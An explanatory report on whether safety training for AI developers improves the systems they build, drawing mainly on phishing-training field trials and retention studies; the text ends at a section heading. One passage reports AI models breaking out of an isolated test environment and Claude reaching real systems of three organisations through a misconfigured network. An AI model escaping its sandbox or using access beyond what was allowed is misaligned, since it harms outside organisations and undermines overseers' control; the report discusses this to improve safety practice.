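# Does educating AI developers about safety risks change what they build?

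## What is being asked and how it can be measured

Safety education for AI developers teaches the people who design, train, test or release AI systems what harm those systems can do and how to prevent it. AI companies run courses for their own staff, outside organisations offer others, and regulators publish guidance or require employers to arrange training. The aim is better safety practice, such as more thorough testing, properly isolated test environments, prompt incident reports, and sometimes delaying a release until a problem is fixed. Developers may enjoy a course and learn a lot from it without changing how they work, so the question is whether the education changes the systems they build.

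Education is attractive partly because it costs less than the alternatives. A course takes a few hours of staff time, while delaying a release or rebuilding a test environment can cost far more. Education is also easy to mandate, since a law can require training without first settling what a safe system would look like. Companies in the European Union must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, though *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Training is also easy to count. *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (Merritt, Hansche and colleagues, 2024), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists attendance, completion rates and cost per participant among the common measures, but says the real goal is to reduce risk, "not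 simply to achieve compliance". A company with a perfect completion record may mistake that record for the goal and put off more expensive measures that would have reduced risk further.

"Education" can be an awareness campaign, a guide or a course. An awareness campaign uses messages, typically posters, newsletters and log-on messages, to make people notice a risk without teaching a skill in depth. A guide is a document of recommended practice that a developer can consult while working. A course teaches a skill over hours or weeks, usually with exercises. *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns* (Bada, Sasse and Nurse, 2019) quotes the line "Awareness is not training" from an older NIST guideline. NIST has since dropped the formal separation because managers used the terms inconsistently. This report keeps it because awareness messages don't teach practical skills such as configuring a network.

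Embedded training teaches people at the moment they fail a simulated attack. It was developed to counter phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. In the usual arrangement, described in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), an employer sends its staff a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link immediately sees a page of instruction. The premise, according to *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), is that feedback stands out more when it follows an error. The equivalent for a decision to release an AI model is not obvious.

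### From information to product

For information to make a product safer, several things have to happen in order. The developer must meet the information (exposure), attend to it, understand it (knowledge), come to think it matters (attitude), decide to act on it (intention), and then act. The action must change the system, and the change must prevent some harm. The psychologist William McGuire drew up a similar, longer list for persuasive messages. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* summarises it as twelve steps, from exposure to the point where a new position becomes a habit, and each step requires all the earlier ones. Because McGuire's subject was persuasion, his list covers only changes in the person, and leaves out the change to the system and the prevention of harm.

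Suppose an engineer tests whether a new AI model can break into computers. She runs the model on a set of machines with fictional targets, and her company's safety course teaches that such a test environment should have no route to the internet. If there is a route, the model may attack a real target.

She may never hear this, perhaps because an outside contractor builds the environments and the company left the contractor's staff off the list for the course. If she is on the list, she may let the video play while she answers messages, and the completion record will look the same as if she had watched. Even if she watches and learns the rule, finding every path out of an environment is a separate skill, which the course may not have taught. She may also doubt that the rule applies to her, since her targets are fictional and nothing in the exercise looks dangerous. Bada and colleagues argue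 that people must accept that advice is relevant, understand how to respond, and be willing to do so "in the face of many other demands", which in her case are a report due on Friday and a manager waiting for it.

Suppose she is convinced and wants to close the connection. The infrastructure team may control the network settings, or she may have the authority to change them but not the time. If she does close the connection, a colleague may reopen it next month to install a package, and without an automatic check nobody will notice. Even a closed environment may fail to prevent harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. That incident prompted the review in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

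Anthropic found a plainer case in its own tests. It had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but an outside testing partner's environments were connected without either company knowing, and Claude got into the real systems of three other organisations. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration, and says that carefully validating every internet path and monitoring the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. Both companies already meant the environments to be sealed, so teaching developers why isolation matters would probably have added little, though teaching them how to verify it might have been more useful.

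Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) describe the middle of this chain in *The behaviour change wheel*, where they argue that behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. They drew on a 1991 consensus meeting of behavioural theorists and on the principle of US criminal law that a prosecutor must show means, opportunity and motive. An engineer who cannot trace a network path lacks capability. Michie and colleagues define opportunity as everything outside the individual that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it, so an engineer with no time or no authority lacks opportunity. Education works mainly on capability and motivation, and can do little about opportunity unless the person being taught is the manager who allocates time and authority.

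*Theory*, a National Academies Press chapter on health communication, adds that a person's intention to act depends on her attitude, what she thinks others expect and do, and whether she believes she can do it. An engineer also learns from seeing senior colleagues skip a safety check. The chapter advises finding out which factor is missing before designing the message. If people already intend to act but can't, they need skills or the removal of a barrier.

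Losses along such a chain compound quickly. If 80% of the developers who reach each of the eight steps also pass it, about 17% get through all of them (0.8 to the eighth power). The 80% is invented, and the calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because developers share software. If one engineer blocks network access in the template for every later test, all of those tests change, regardless of what the rest of the class does. An average over trainees can therefore understate a course's effect on the product. It can also overstate that effect if everyone learns to perform by hand a check that the company's tools already ran.

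Studies measure different steps in the chain from education to harm. Attendance records show exposure, quizzes measure knowledge, questionnaires measure attitude and intention, and a simulated attack or a programming task measures action. Measuring the system itself requires counting flaws in what a team ships, and measuring harm requires waiting for incidents, which may be rare. A good result at an early step is evidence about a later one only to the extent that the early step affects the later one.

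### Measuring an effect

Suppose a company trains its developers and they make fewer mistakes the following year. The training may be the reason, but the company may also have bought better tools, or its most careless developers may have left. Measuring the training's effect means comparing this result with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the training. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers use a control group of people in the same experiment who do not get the training. If researchers assign people to the two groups at random, the groups should differ on average only in the training.

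When training isn't assigned at random, trained and untrained people may differ because of who took the training, not because of what it did. This is called a selection effect. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* points out that employees often receive training because they behaved riskily, which makes the trained group look worse than it should. A voluntary course on AI safety would likely have the opposite problem, since the people who sign up probably cared about the subject beforehand and many would have been careful anyway.

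Selection can also bias a randomised experiment. If half the people who are offered a course finish it, comparing the finishers with the whole control group means comparing conscientious people with everybody. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) distinguish the effect of assigning people to an intervention from the effect of adhering to it in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of trials. An employer deciding whether to make a course compulsory mostly needs to know the effect of assignment. Because developers talk to one another, a researcher may prefer to assign whole teams, but twenty teams of ten people usually provide less information than two hundred unconnected individuals. An analysis that ignores this will overstate the study's precision.

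For yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest measure is a difference in percentage points. If the failure rate (the share of people who click the link in a simulated phishing message) is 20% in an untrained group and 15% in a trained group, the difference is 5 percentage points. This is also a relative reduction of 25%, since 5 is a quarter of 20. People selling the training will prefer the relative figure because it looks larger. Another measure, the odds ratio, divides the odds of clicking in the trained group by the odds in the untrained group. The trained group has 15 clicks for every 85 non-clicks, which gives odds of 0.176. The untrained group has 20 for every 80, which gives odds of 0.25, so the odds ratio is 0.71. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. A ratio of 0.71 means that the odds of clicking are 29% lower, which is not the same as 29% fewer clicks, although the two percentages are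 close when the outcome is rare.

Any such figure is an estimate from a limited sample, and Higgins and colleagues want each one reported with a measure of its uncertainty. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The interval around the 5-point gap runs from about 1.7 to 8.3 points with 1,000 people in each group, but from about −5.5 to 15.5 points with 100 in each. The smaller study's result is compatible with training that helps a great deal or does some harm.

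Test scores call for something else, because one study marks out of 10 and another out of 100. The effect size d puts them on a common scale by dividing the difference between the two averages by the spread of the scores. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the version for two separate groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / S, where S = √{ [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

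M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the trained and untrained groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically lie from the average. S combines s₁ and s₂ into a single standard deviation. Suppose 50 trained developers average 65 marks on a security test with a standard deviation of 9, and 50 untrained developers average 60 with a standard deviation of 11. Then S = √[(49 × 81 + 49 × 121) / 98] = √101, or about 10.05, and d = 5 / 10.05, or about 0.5, so the training raised the average by about half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a trained developer picked at random would score higher than an untrained one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the training had no effect.

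Researchers commonly call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens considers these labels arbitrary, and remarks that an intervention that reduces suicide can matter enormously even with a d of 0.1. The value of d also depends on how spread out the scores are, so the same five marks would give a d of only 0.25 in a more mixed group with a standard deviation of 20. Studies that test the same people before and after a course sometimes divide by the spread of the individual changes instead. When the two sets of scores correlate strongly, that spread is smaller, so the same gain gives a larger reported d.

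### Three tasks compared

There is little direct evidence on how educating developers affects the AI systems they build, so much of the argument has to rely on evidence from two related tasks, avoiding phishing links and secure coding. Secure coding means writing software that attackers cannot misuse, and a vulnerability is a flaw they can exploit. In the table below, a slip is a mistake that the person would have corrected on noticing it, and a choice means accepting a known risk for the sake of something else.

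| Task | Who acts | Slip or choice | Who bears the cost | Can anyone measure the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a phishing link | Any employee, alone, within seconds | Mostly a slip | The employee and the employer, sometimes their customers | Yes: software records each click |
| Writing secure code | A developer, often with a reviewer | Often a slip or a gap in knowledge, sometimes a choice under deadline | The software's users and the company that sells it | In part: researchers can count vulnerabilities in a set task, but flaws in real products may stay hidden for years |
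| Making a safety decision about an AI system | Developers and managers, sometimes an outside contractor | Often a choice, though misconfigurations are slips | Users and outsiders, as well as the company | With difficulty: decisions differ, serious harm is rare, and experts may disagree about the right answer |

Secure coding is the closest analogue with a long record. In both cases, the trainees are developers making something other people will rely on. A vulnerable program works normally until someone attacks it, and a safety flaw in an AI system can also go unnoticed. Security work also competes with new features for developers' time. The analogy is very close for engineering tasks such as isolating a test environment, but it weakens for decisions made higher in the organisation. A programmer who has learned the safe way to write a database query can usually just write it, whereas the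 decision to hold back a model belongs to managers with a launch date. Results from secure coding therefore probably overstate how much education can change such decisions.

Phishing is further off. The employee looks at one message for a few seconds and builds nothing. What it offers is better experiments: an employer can divide thousands of staff at random, send them all the same message and record what each of them did, and large workplace studies exist, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) among them. The control group is essential here because failure rates depend heavily on how convincing the message is. (NIST has a scale, the Phish Scale, for grading that difficulty.)

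Such trials are good evidence on whether busy people attend to material from their employer and whether it changes what they do next. They cannot show what happens between one person's action and a finished product. Phishing results would also not settle the matter for developers, whether the training worked or failed. Developers generally have time to look something up before they commit a piece of work, so education might help them even if it fails with phishing. It might also work with phishing but not with developers, because leaving a fake email alone takes an employee almost no effort, while delaying a release can cost a company a lot of money.

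## Field experiments on phishing training at work

Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, sent its staff eight rounds of fake phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses how 19,789 employees responded. The organisation had randomly assigned them to five groups of roughly 3,950 people. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link reached an error page that did not mention phishing. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked reached a training page. Two of these groups got a static page to read, and two got a series of questions to answer. In each pair, one group got general advice and the other got an explanation of the email each person had just fallen for. The ten emails used different pretexts, or lures, such as a suspended account, a shared document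 or a new vacation policy. Each lure went to some people in every group.

Training helped a little. On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group, so about 17 fewer people would click for every 1,000 who receive one of these emails. If each of the ten lures counts equally, the failure rate was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the trained groups.

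Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the lure, the month, the order of the emails and each person's earlier failures. The odds ratio was 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance. That ratio implies about 11 fewer clicks per 1,000 at the untrained rate of 13.8%, which is smaller than the raw gap of 17.

The choice of lure affected click rates far more than eight months of training did. On the least successful email, a password reset, 1.8% of recipients clicked, while 30.8% clicked on the one about vacation policy. Training visibly reduced clicks on one of the weak lures, a warning about a compromised login, where 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1.1% of the trained groups. On the vacation email, the rates were 31.0% for the control group and 30.8% for the trained groups.

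The effect is small partly because embedded training reaches only the people who click, about a tenth of the staff in a typical month. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven emails but failed on the eighth. Someone who ignores one fake email may still fall for another, but the method gives that person no training. Sutter (2022), in *Influential factors of Phishing awareness training*, found something similar in a programme with more than 31,000 participants, 66% of whom never fell for an email asking for their password in twelve weeks. The gap of 1.7 points is thus the effect of assigning people to training, averaged over many who never saw any, and the effect on those who did see it may be larger.

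More than half of all sessions on the training page ended within ten seconds, and more than three quarters ended within a minute. In 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the version, the page recorded no time at all, though a few of these people may have had a browser that blocked the timer. Employees pressed the button at the end to complete the training in only 24% of sessions. They were no more likely to finish on their first visit than on later ones, so boredom with repeated training does not explain the low completion rate. AI companies that send their developers a safety guide should expect some of the same neglect, although a developer who needs the guide for a current task has a better reason to read it than a nurse who has just discovered that an email was a trick.

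One result looks more promising. People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who got the same material but didn't finish it. But people chose whether to finish, so this may be a selection effect, since someone who answers every question about a phishing email is probably careful with email anyway. Ho and colleagues think education explains at least part of the difference, because people who completed a static page did no better than those who abandoned it, and a pure selection effect should have appeared with both kinds of training.

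That argument isn't decisive, because people who finish interactive training may be more careful to begin with. Finishing a static page takes only a scroll and a click, while finishing an interactive one requires answering every question. The randomised comparison shows no large advantage for interactive material. With each lure weighted equally, the interactive groups failed 12.0% of the time and the static groups 12.1%, though so few people finished the training that a real benefit to them would hardly show in the average. Selection can also make training look harmful. Each additional static session a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing later, but only people who keep failing get the chance to complete several sessions.

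All staff also had to take an online security course once a year, and Ho and colleagues checked whether those who had taken it recently did better. For every additional 30 days since completion, the odds ratio for failing a test was 0.998, with an interval from 0.996 to 1.000, so people who had taken the course nearly a year earlier did about as well as people who had just finished it. This finding is correlational because the dates weren't randomly assigned. Hiring dates largely set the schedule, which limits bias, but about 16% of employees were overdue and may have differed from the rest in other ways. There was also no group that had never taken the course, so the data can't rule out a permanent benefit to everyone. The result is evidence against a benefit that is strong at first and fades within the year.

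### A trial in which training backfired

In an earlier trial, employees who were offered training fell for more fake emails than those who weren't. In *Phishing in Organizations*, a team at ETH Zurich followed 14,733 employees of a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services for 15 months, during which the company sent each of them eight fake emails. Half of them, chosen at random, were shown a training page if they fell for an email, for example by entering their password, and the other half were not. Each half received about 59,000 emails. The half with training clicked 3,593 times, or roughly 61 times per 1,000 emails, and the other half clicked 3,087 times, or roughly 52 per 1,000. The gap was wider for dangerous actions such as submitting a password, with 2,730 in the half with training and 2,155 in the other.

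One possible reason the Zurich training page made people more careless, despite its sound advice, is that it made them feel protected. The Zurich team sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and received 151 complete answers. Among those who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some of them may have thought the page was a security product that had just blocked a real attack, which would have given them good reason to worry less about the next email. This explanation is plausible but rests on a small number of volunteers. The San Diego trial used similar static pages and did not reproduce the harm. When each lure was given equal weight, both of its static groups failed less often than the control group. The harm may therefore depend on the company or on how its page looked. A safety course could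 have a similar side effect at an AI company if developers concluded from it that somebody else had the risk under control.

The same experiment tested warnings as an alternative to training. The company added a warning to the top of some of the fake emails, again at random, saying that the message looked suspicious. People without a warning clicked 3,964 times. Those who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, or 64% less, and a longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did about as well, with 1,289 clicks. These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat. The company put warnings only on its own fake emails and not on real messages that its filter found doubtful, so employees could learn that a warning meant a test. Still, the warnings reduced clicks many times more than training did in either trial, and they didn't require employees to remember anything.

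### Content and reminders

If hardly anyone reads the page, embedded training may work mainly by reminding people who get caught that phishing exists, rather than through its advice.

In *Going Spear Phishing*, Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) report a trial in which they sent three fake emails in 2011 to 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC. People in the control group who clicked got a notice that they had fallen for a phishing email, with no advice on how to spot the next one. Those who clicked in the other four groups got the notice and the advice, in one of four wordings that stressed either the harm done or the harm avoided, to themselves or to their colleagues. Although the researchers designed the trial for another purpose, it compares the notice plus advice with the notice alone.

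Of the people who had clicked on the first email, 34% of those given the advice clicked on the second, compared with 36% of those given only the notice. The wording made no difference either. But the control group included only 173 people who had clicked on the first email, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10.6 points in favour of the advice to 5.5 points against it, so the trial cannot rule out a useful effect. If the advice had no effect, one reason may be that many people didn't read it. Several employees told the help desk that they suspected the training page was part of the attack and closed it. According to an account from Vanderbilt University, where one of the researchers was a dean, many people left the page too soon to have read the text.

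The Zurich team tested this directly in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, an experiment with 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company. Each employee received three simulated phishing emails within six weeks. Entering login details counted as a failure, but clicking alone did not. After a failure, some people saw a training page immediately, some received a link to it the next morning, and some got no training. Within each of these groups, the team assigned some people to a deterrent and others to a reward. The deterrent was an email, copied to the person's manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The reward was a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email. For people who failed at least once, the table gives the share who failed twice and the share who failed all three times.

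| What followed a failure | People who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Link to training the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Deterrent email, no training | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page at once and deterrent email | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

All four responses worked better than no response. The deterrent email contained no advice about phishing, yet the team found no statistically significant difference between it and the training page in how many people entered their details again. (A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce.) People who received the deterrent also clicked on fewer links. Adding the training page to the deterrent did not significantly improve the results further. The chocolates had no detectable effect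 on failures or reports.

The team concluded that embedded training works as a periodic reminder and that its content contributes little. Interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost all who had seen the training page said they had not gone through it, usually because they lacked time or already knew they had failed a test. One person who did read it found "all the rules you know" but had still failed all three tests. Several said they valued the exercises because they needed reminding.

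This evidence has weaknesses. The team never sent a plain reminder, only reminders with a training page or a threat, and copying in someone's manager is more than a nudge. The groups were also small once the team had excluded everyone who never failed. The 7.9% in the top row is ten people, and the 0.7% below it is one. With groups this small, finding no significant difference between training and deterrents does not show that they work equally well, but the trial gives no reason to credit the training's content.

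A reminder effect would explain part of the pattern across the trials. Caputo and colleagues gave their control group a reminder and found no benefit from the advice. The control groups in San Diego and in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* got no reminder, and training did help. But in *Phishing in Organizations*, the control group got no reminder and still did better than the trained group. The Zurich team suggests that the emails in that study came too far apart, so people stopped being vigilant before the next one arrived. That could explain why the training didn't help, but not why the trained group did worse.

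This matters for AI developers because a reminder can only remind people of what they already know. It cannot teach an engineer how to trace a network path. Phishing trials provide little evidence about how well such skills can be taught, because most employees already have the little skill needed to recognise a suspicious email.

### Why other studies are more favourable

Many published results are much better than these. Kumaraguru and Sheng (2008), in *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training*, tested a method of embedded training that had worked in the laboratory at a Portuguese company and concluded that the benefits held up there. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021), which used a much larger set of fake emails than earlier work, reports that employees clicked less often in later phases of a long campaign. Companies that sell training publish the largest figures. KnowBe4's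 *Analyzing Training Impact* gives an average improvement of 86.8% for client organisations with at least 10,000 employees, which would cut their initial failure rate of 40.5% to about 5%.

*Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023) is detailed enough to show where such gains can come from. An Israeli financial institution with nearly 5,000 employees sent out three waves of fake phishing emails, three months apart, with training material before the second and third. The failure rate fell from 25% to 13% and then to 7%, while the share of people who reported the email rose from 8% to 18%. This would be a great success if training alone had produced it.

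However, almost everybody got the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and the lures changed from wave to wave. In the first wave, about two thirds of the emails addressed people by name and matched their interests, for instance by offering a choice of holiday gifts. About 32% of recipients clicked on these, compared with 10% for a general message about COVID-19. In the third wave, only a little over a third of the emails were personalized. With the third wave's mix of emails, the first wave's failure rate would have been about 18% instead of 25%. So the change in mix accounts for roughly 7 of the 18 points by which the rate fell.

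The other 11 points may be partly due to training. Failure rates fell for both kinds of email, from 32% to 12% for personal ones and from 10% to 5% for general ones. But the "general" emails included both an ice cream coupon and a pandemic notice, and one may have been less tempting than the other. Hillman and colleagues varied the timing and wording of the training in a few branches, with at most 218 people, and neither made much difference. This is some evidence against the idea that the training's content produced the decline.

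The Washington trial shows how badly a comparison over time can mislead. In it, 60% of participants clicked on the first email and 32% on the second, but people who had received only the notice did about as well as people who had received the advice. Without a control group, training would have appeared to nearly halve the failure rate. Caputo and colleagues attributed the general fall to a difference between the emails, the first of which seemed to come from inside the organisation and the second from outside. They had tested their original emails on 50 employees beforehand to make sure that they were equally hard to recognise as phishing, but the first still turned out much harder than expected.

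Comparisons between organisations are no more reliable. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analysed more than 68,000 emails sent to staff at 36 organisations over three years and found large differences between industries. A vendor's average can therefore change because its mix of clients changes, as well as because it chooses different lures. Similarly, if an AI company gave its developers a safety quiz before and after a course, their scores could rise because the second quiz was easier.

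Some favourable studies are harder to dismiss. Ho and colleagues describe one by Siadati and colleagues (2017), who analysed eight months of embedded training at a company with 19,000 employees. Each employee received a random selection from 26 lures, so the researchers could separate the difficulty of the emails from other influences. They concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive phishing. But the company had not assigned the training at random, so that conclusion depends on a statistical model having accounted for every relevant difference. Programmes may also do better if they run for longer, like the year of continuous training that *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed at 20 organisations.

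Weak designs and changing lures explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because two of the randomised trials also found a benefit. The San Diego trial found a small one, and *Content, Nudges and Incentives* found a larger one among people who had already failed once.

Reporting matters as well as clicking, because an employee who reports a phishing email lets the security team block it for everyone else. A modest rise in reports could therefore be worth more than a modest fall in clicks. In *Phishing in Organizations*, about a tenth of all reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes of its delivery. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, so the San Diego training could have been more useful than its failure rates suggest. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be a developer who reports a model's strange behaviour early enough for other teams to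 look for it.

### Would better training work?

The training industry blames the disappointing trial results on poor delivery. This explanation has some merit, because employees in San Diego left three quarters of their sessions unfinished, and in *Phishing in Organizations* nobody had to read the page. The trials show that offering people training does little, but not that people who take it learn nothing. If the industry is right, compulsory training with proper exercises should do better.

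Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training of that kind at an American financial technology firm. The firm randomly assigned some employees to compulsory video lectures with a quiz, and others to the lectures followed by interactive exercises in spotting suspicious features of sample emails. A control group was trained only after the test. Within three months of the training, each person received one fake email. Of the 12,511 people in the analysis, 10.5% of those with training clicked, compared with 9.8% of those without it. The exercises made no significant difference. As before, the lure did make a difference, with a failure rate of 7.0% for emails rated easy to detect on NIST's Phish Scale and 15.0% for those rated hard.

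The paper's title overstates its results. For legal reasons, the firm needed nearly everyone to complete the annual training, so the control group had only 462 members. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.1 points in favour of training to 3.5 points against it, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as large as San Diego's 1.7 points. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, such as halving the failure rate.

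Training may also have helped with the hardest emails. Its effect was 9 to 10 points more favourable on hard emails than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis count this hypothesis as unsupported, although the overall test for this pattern gave a p-value of 0.014. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real pattern, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant.) The evidence is weak, however, because only about 170 untrained people received a hard email if the emails were spread evenly. The same data also suggest that training made people click more on easy emails, which is difficult to explain.

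The results on reporting are equally uncertain. In the full sample, 9.7% of trained people and 8.9% of untrained people reported the email, a difference that chance could easily produce. An abstract from CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same research. That stage included about 4,000 people and found significant differences in reporting after training. If this is the same project, the difference was no longer significant in the larger sample.

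Other attempts to make people take the training have not worked noticeably better. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, employees in the deterrent groups who failed twice had to complete the training, and their managers checked that they did. They did no better afterwards than comparable employees who did not have to complete it, but this comparison involved only a few dozen people. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Gordon and colleagues (2019) at an American healthcare system that required staff who had failed at least five tests to take an intensive course. These staff kept failing more often than their colleagues, but the employer had picked them for their failures, so they might have done even worse without the course.

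The industry's reply also implies that its training may have less effect in ordinary workplaces. The training pages used in San Diego came from Proofpoint, a large vendor, or were adapted from its material, and a specialist company designed the page in *Phishing in Organizations* according to published advice on good practice. Employers who buy such products mostly use them with busy staff who want to get back to work. If training succeeds only under conditions that few workplaces provide, most buyers will get the smaller effect, even if vendors can blame the delivery.

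A very different kind of teaching might still succeed. Ho and colleagues mention live instructors who could find out what each person has misunderstood and explain it. They doubt that an employer could afford this for thousands of people, and they expect money to do more against phishing if it is spent on technical protection, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. Cost would be less of an obstacle for a team of a few dozen AI developers, whose decisions may each affect a great many users.

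## How long the effects of training last

A live course might teach a small team of developers more than a web page would, but the company also needs to know how much they will remember when they need it. Researchers call the shrinking of a training effect over time "decay" and measure it with a retention study. They test people before the training, again just after it to see how much they gained, and then at set intervals to see how much of that gain remains.

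Ideally, different people take the test each time. Someone who sorts the same twenty emails in January and June may do well in June because of practice from the first test rather than the course. The people who return after several months may also be the ones who cared most about the subject. Testing new people at each interval avoids both problems, but it requires many more people, and the groups may differ by chance. A control group is also useful because a widely reported attack can make everyone more careful for a while.

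### A tutorial at a German land survey office

*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) studied a course at a German state office that keeps maps and land registers. The office has about 2,200 employees, most of them with a technical background. From October 2018, it required them all to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on general security, phishing and passwords, in groups of about forty. In the phishing part, an instructor showed example emails one at a time, asked the audience to judge each one, and then explained the right answer.

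The tests were voluntary, and 409 people took part. Each of them sorted screenshots of ten phishing emails and ten legitimate ones. Counting only the phishing emails they caught would reward anyone who called every email a fake, so the researchers used a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of phishing emails that a person identifies, and F is the share of legitimate emails that the person mistakes for phishing. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who identifies 80% of the phishing emails and mistakes 20% of the legitimate ones for phishing scores 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7. Guessing gives a score of about 0. This d′ is a test score, not the effect size d. The table covers people who attended the tutorial but got no reminder, with a different group tested each time.

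| When the group took the test | People | Average d′ | p-value, compared with the group tested before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | |
| Just after | 35 | 2.13 | below 0.001 |
| 4 months later | 34 | 1.60 | 0.034 |
| 6 months later | 37 | 1.45 | 0.123 |
| 8 months later | 54 | 1.39 | 0.155 |
| 12 months later | 36 | 1.55 | 0.060 |

Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the benefit of training lasted at least four months but had worn off after six. They recommend a reminder at six months and suggest reconsidering standards that require training only once a year, such as the one for companies that handle payment cards.

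The scores fell substantially, but the six-month limit is less certain than it seems. About half of the initial gain was gone after four months and about two thirds after six. The remaining third was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain at six months runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, which includes both no benefit and most of the original gain. The scores at four and six months are also too close to show that anything changed between them. The group tested after a year did slightly better than those tested after six or eight months, which would be unexpected if the effect had simply worn off by then. Much of the gain probably disappeared within four months, but the study was too small to show what happened to the rest.

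At six months, the researchers gave each of four other groups, of 31 to 43 people, a different reminder and tested them immediately afterwards. The group that watched a video presenting the tutorial's phishing content as a story scored 1.80, and the group that explored two interactive example emails scored 1.73. Those who read a full text with pictures scored 1.61, and those who read a short text with only the rules for spotting phishing scored 1.56. All but the short-text group did significantly better than the group tested before the tutorial. Six months after the reminders, the video group scored 1.77 and the interactive group scored 1.96. The office decided to send both of those reminders to all its staff every six months.

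The evidence for preferring those two is weak. The researchers found no significant difference between the kinds of reminder, and by the end they could match the earlier and later answers of only 12 to 17 people per group. They also contradict themselves about the full text, reporting a significant benefit after a year in one passage and no significant benefit in another. They compared scores after the reminders with scores from before the tutorial, but a comparison with people who attended the tutorial and got no reminder is more useful. Those people scored 1.45 at six months, and the difference from the video group's 1.80 could easily be due to chance.

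### Five months, or four weeks

Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing awareness and education*, tested people after five months to narrow down when to give a reminder. They turned the tutorial's material into an online course for university students, who had to pass an exercise after each chapter. The students caught 63% of phishing emails before the course, 90% just after it and 85% five months later, so the researchers recommend a reminder after about six months.

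Only 16 of the 46 students who started are in the analysis, however. They saw the same screenshots all three times, and there was no untrained group. The average also doesn't show that the students lost all their improvement on one skill. They caught 46% of web addresses with a small change, such as "arnazon" for "amazon", before the course, 71% just after it and 42% five months later. At the end, they caught all the addresses that looked nothing like the real one. If developers forget in the same way, they may remember that a test environment needs isolating but lose the harder skill of finding an obscure route out of it.

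A later experiment did include untrained people. Berens, Mossano and Volkamer (2023), in *Taking 5 minutes protects you for 5 months*, showed a five-minute video to some members of an online panel in Germany, and 79 people remained in the analysis five months later. Some participants saw a link's real address in a box beside the link as well as at the bottom of the window, while others saw it only at the bottom. With the box, people who had watched the video caught 89% of phishing emails at first and 82% five months later, while those who hadn't watched it caught about 63% both times. Without the box, the video group fell from 81% to 60% and was no longer significantly better than the untrained group. The groups were small, with 15 to 24 people each, but the difference suggests that people keep using what they learned for longer if their software puts the relevant information in front of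 them.

Other researchers found much faster decay. Lastdrager, Carvajal Gallardo and colleagues (2017), in *How Effective is Anti-Phishing Training for Children?*, trained pupils at Dutch primary schools, whose ability to detect phishing had returned to its earlier level after four weeks. But *School of Phish* (2009), a trial of embedded training with 515 participants, found that people retained what they had learned after 28 days. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021), a review, concludes that the results on retention contradict each other. The courses, tests and ages of the participants differ too much for any single figure, whether one month or six, to serve as a general rule.

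### A year of continuous training

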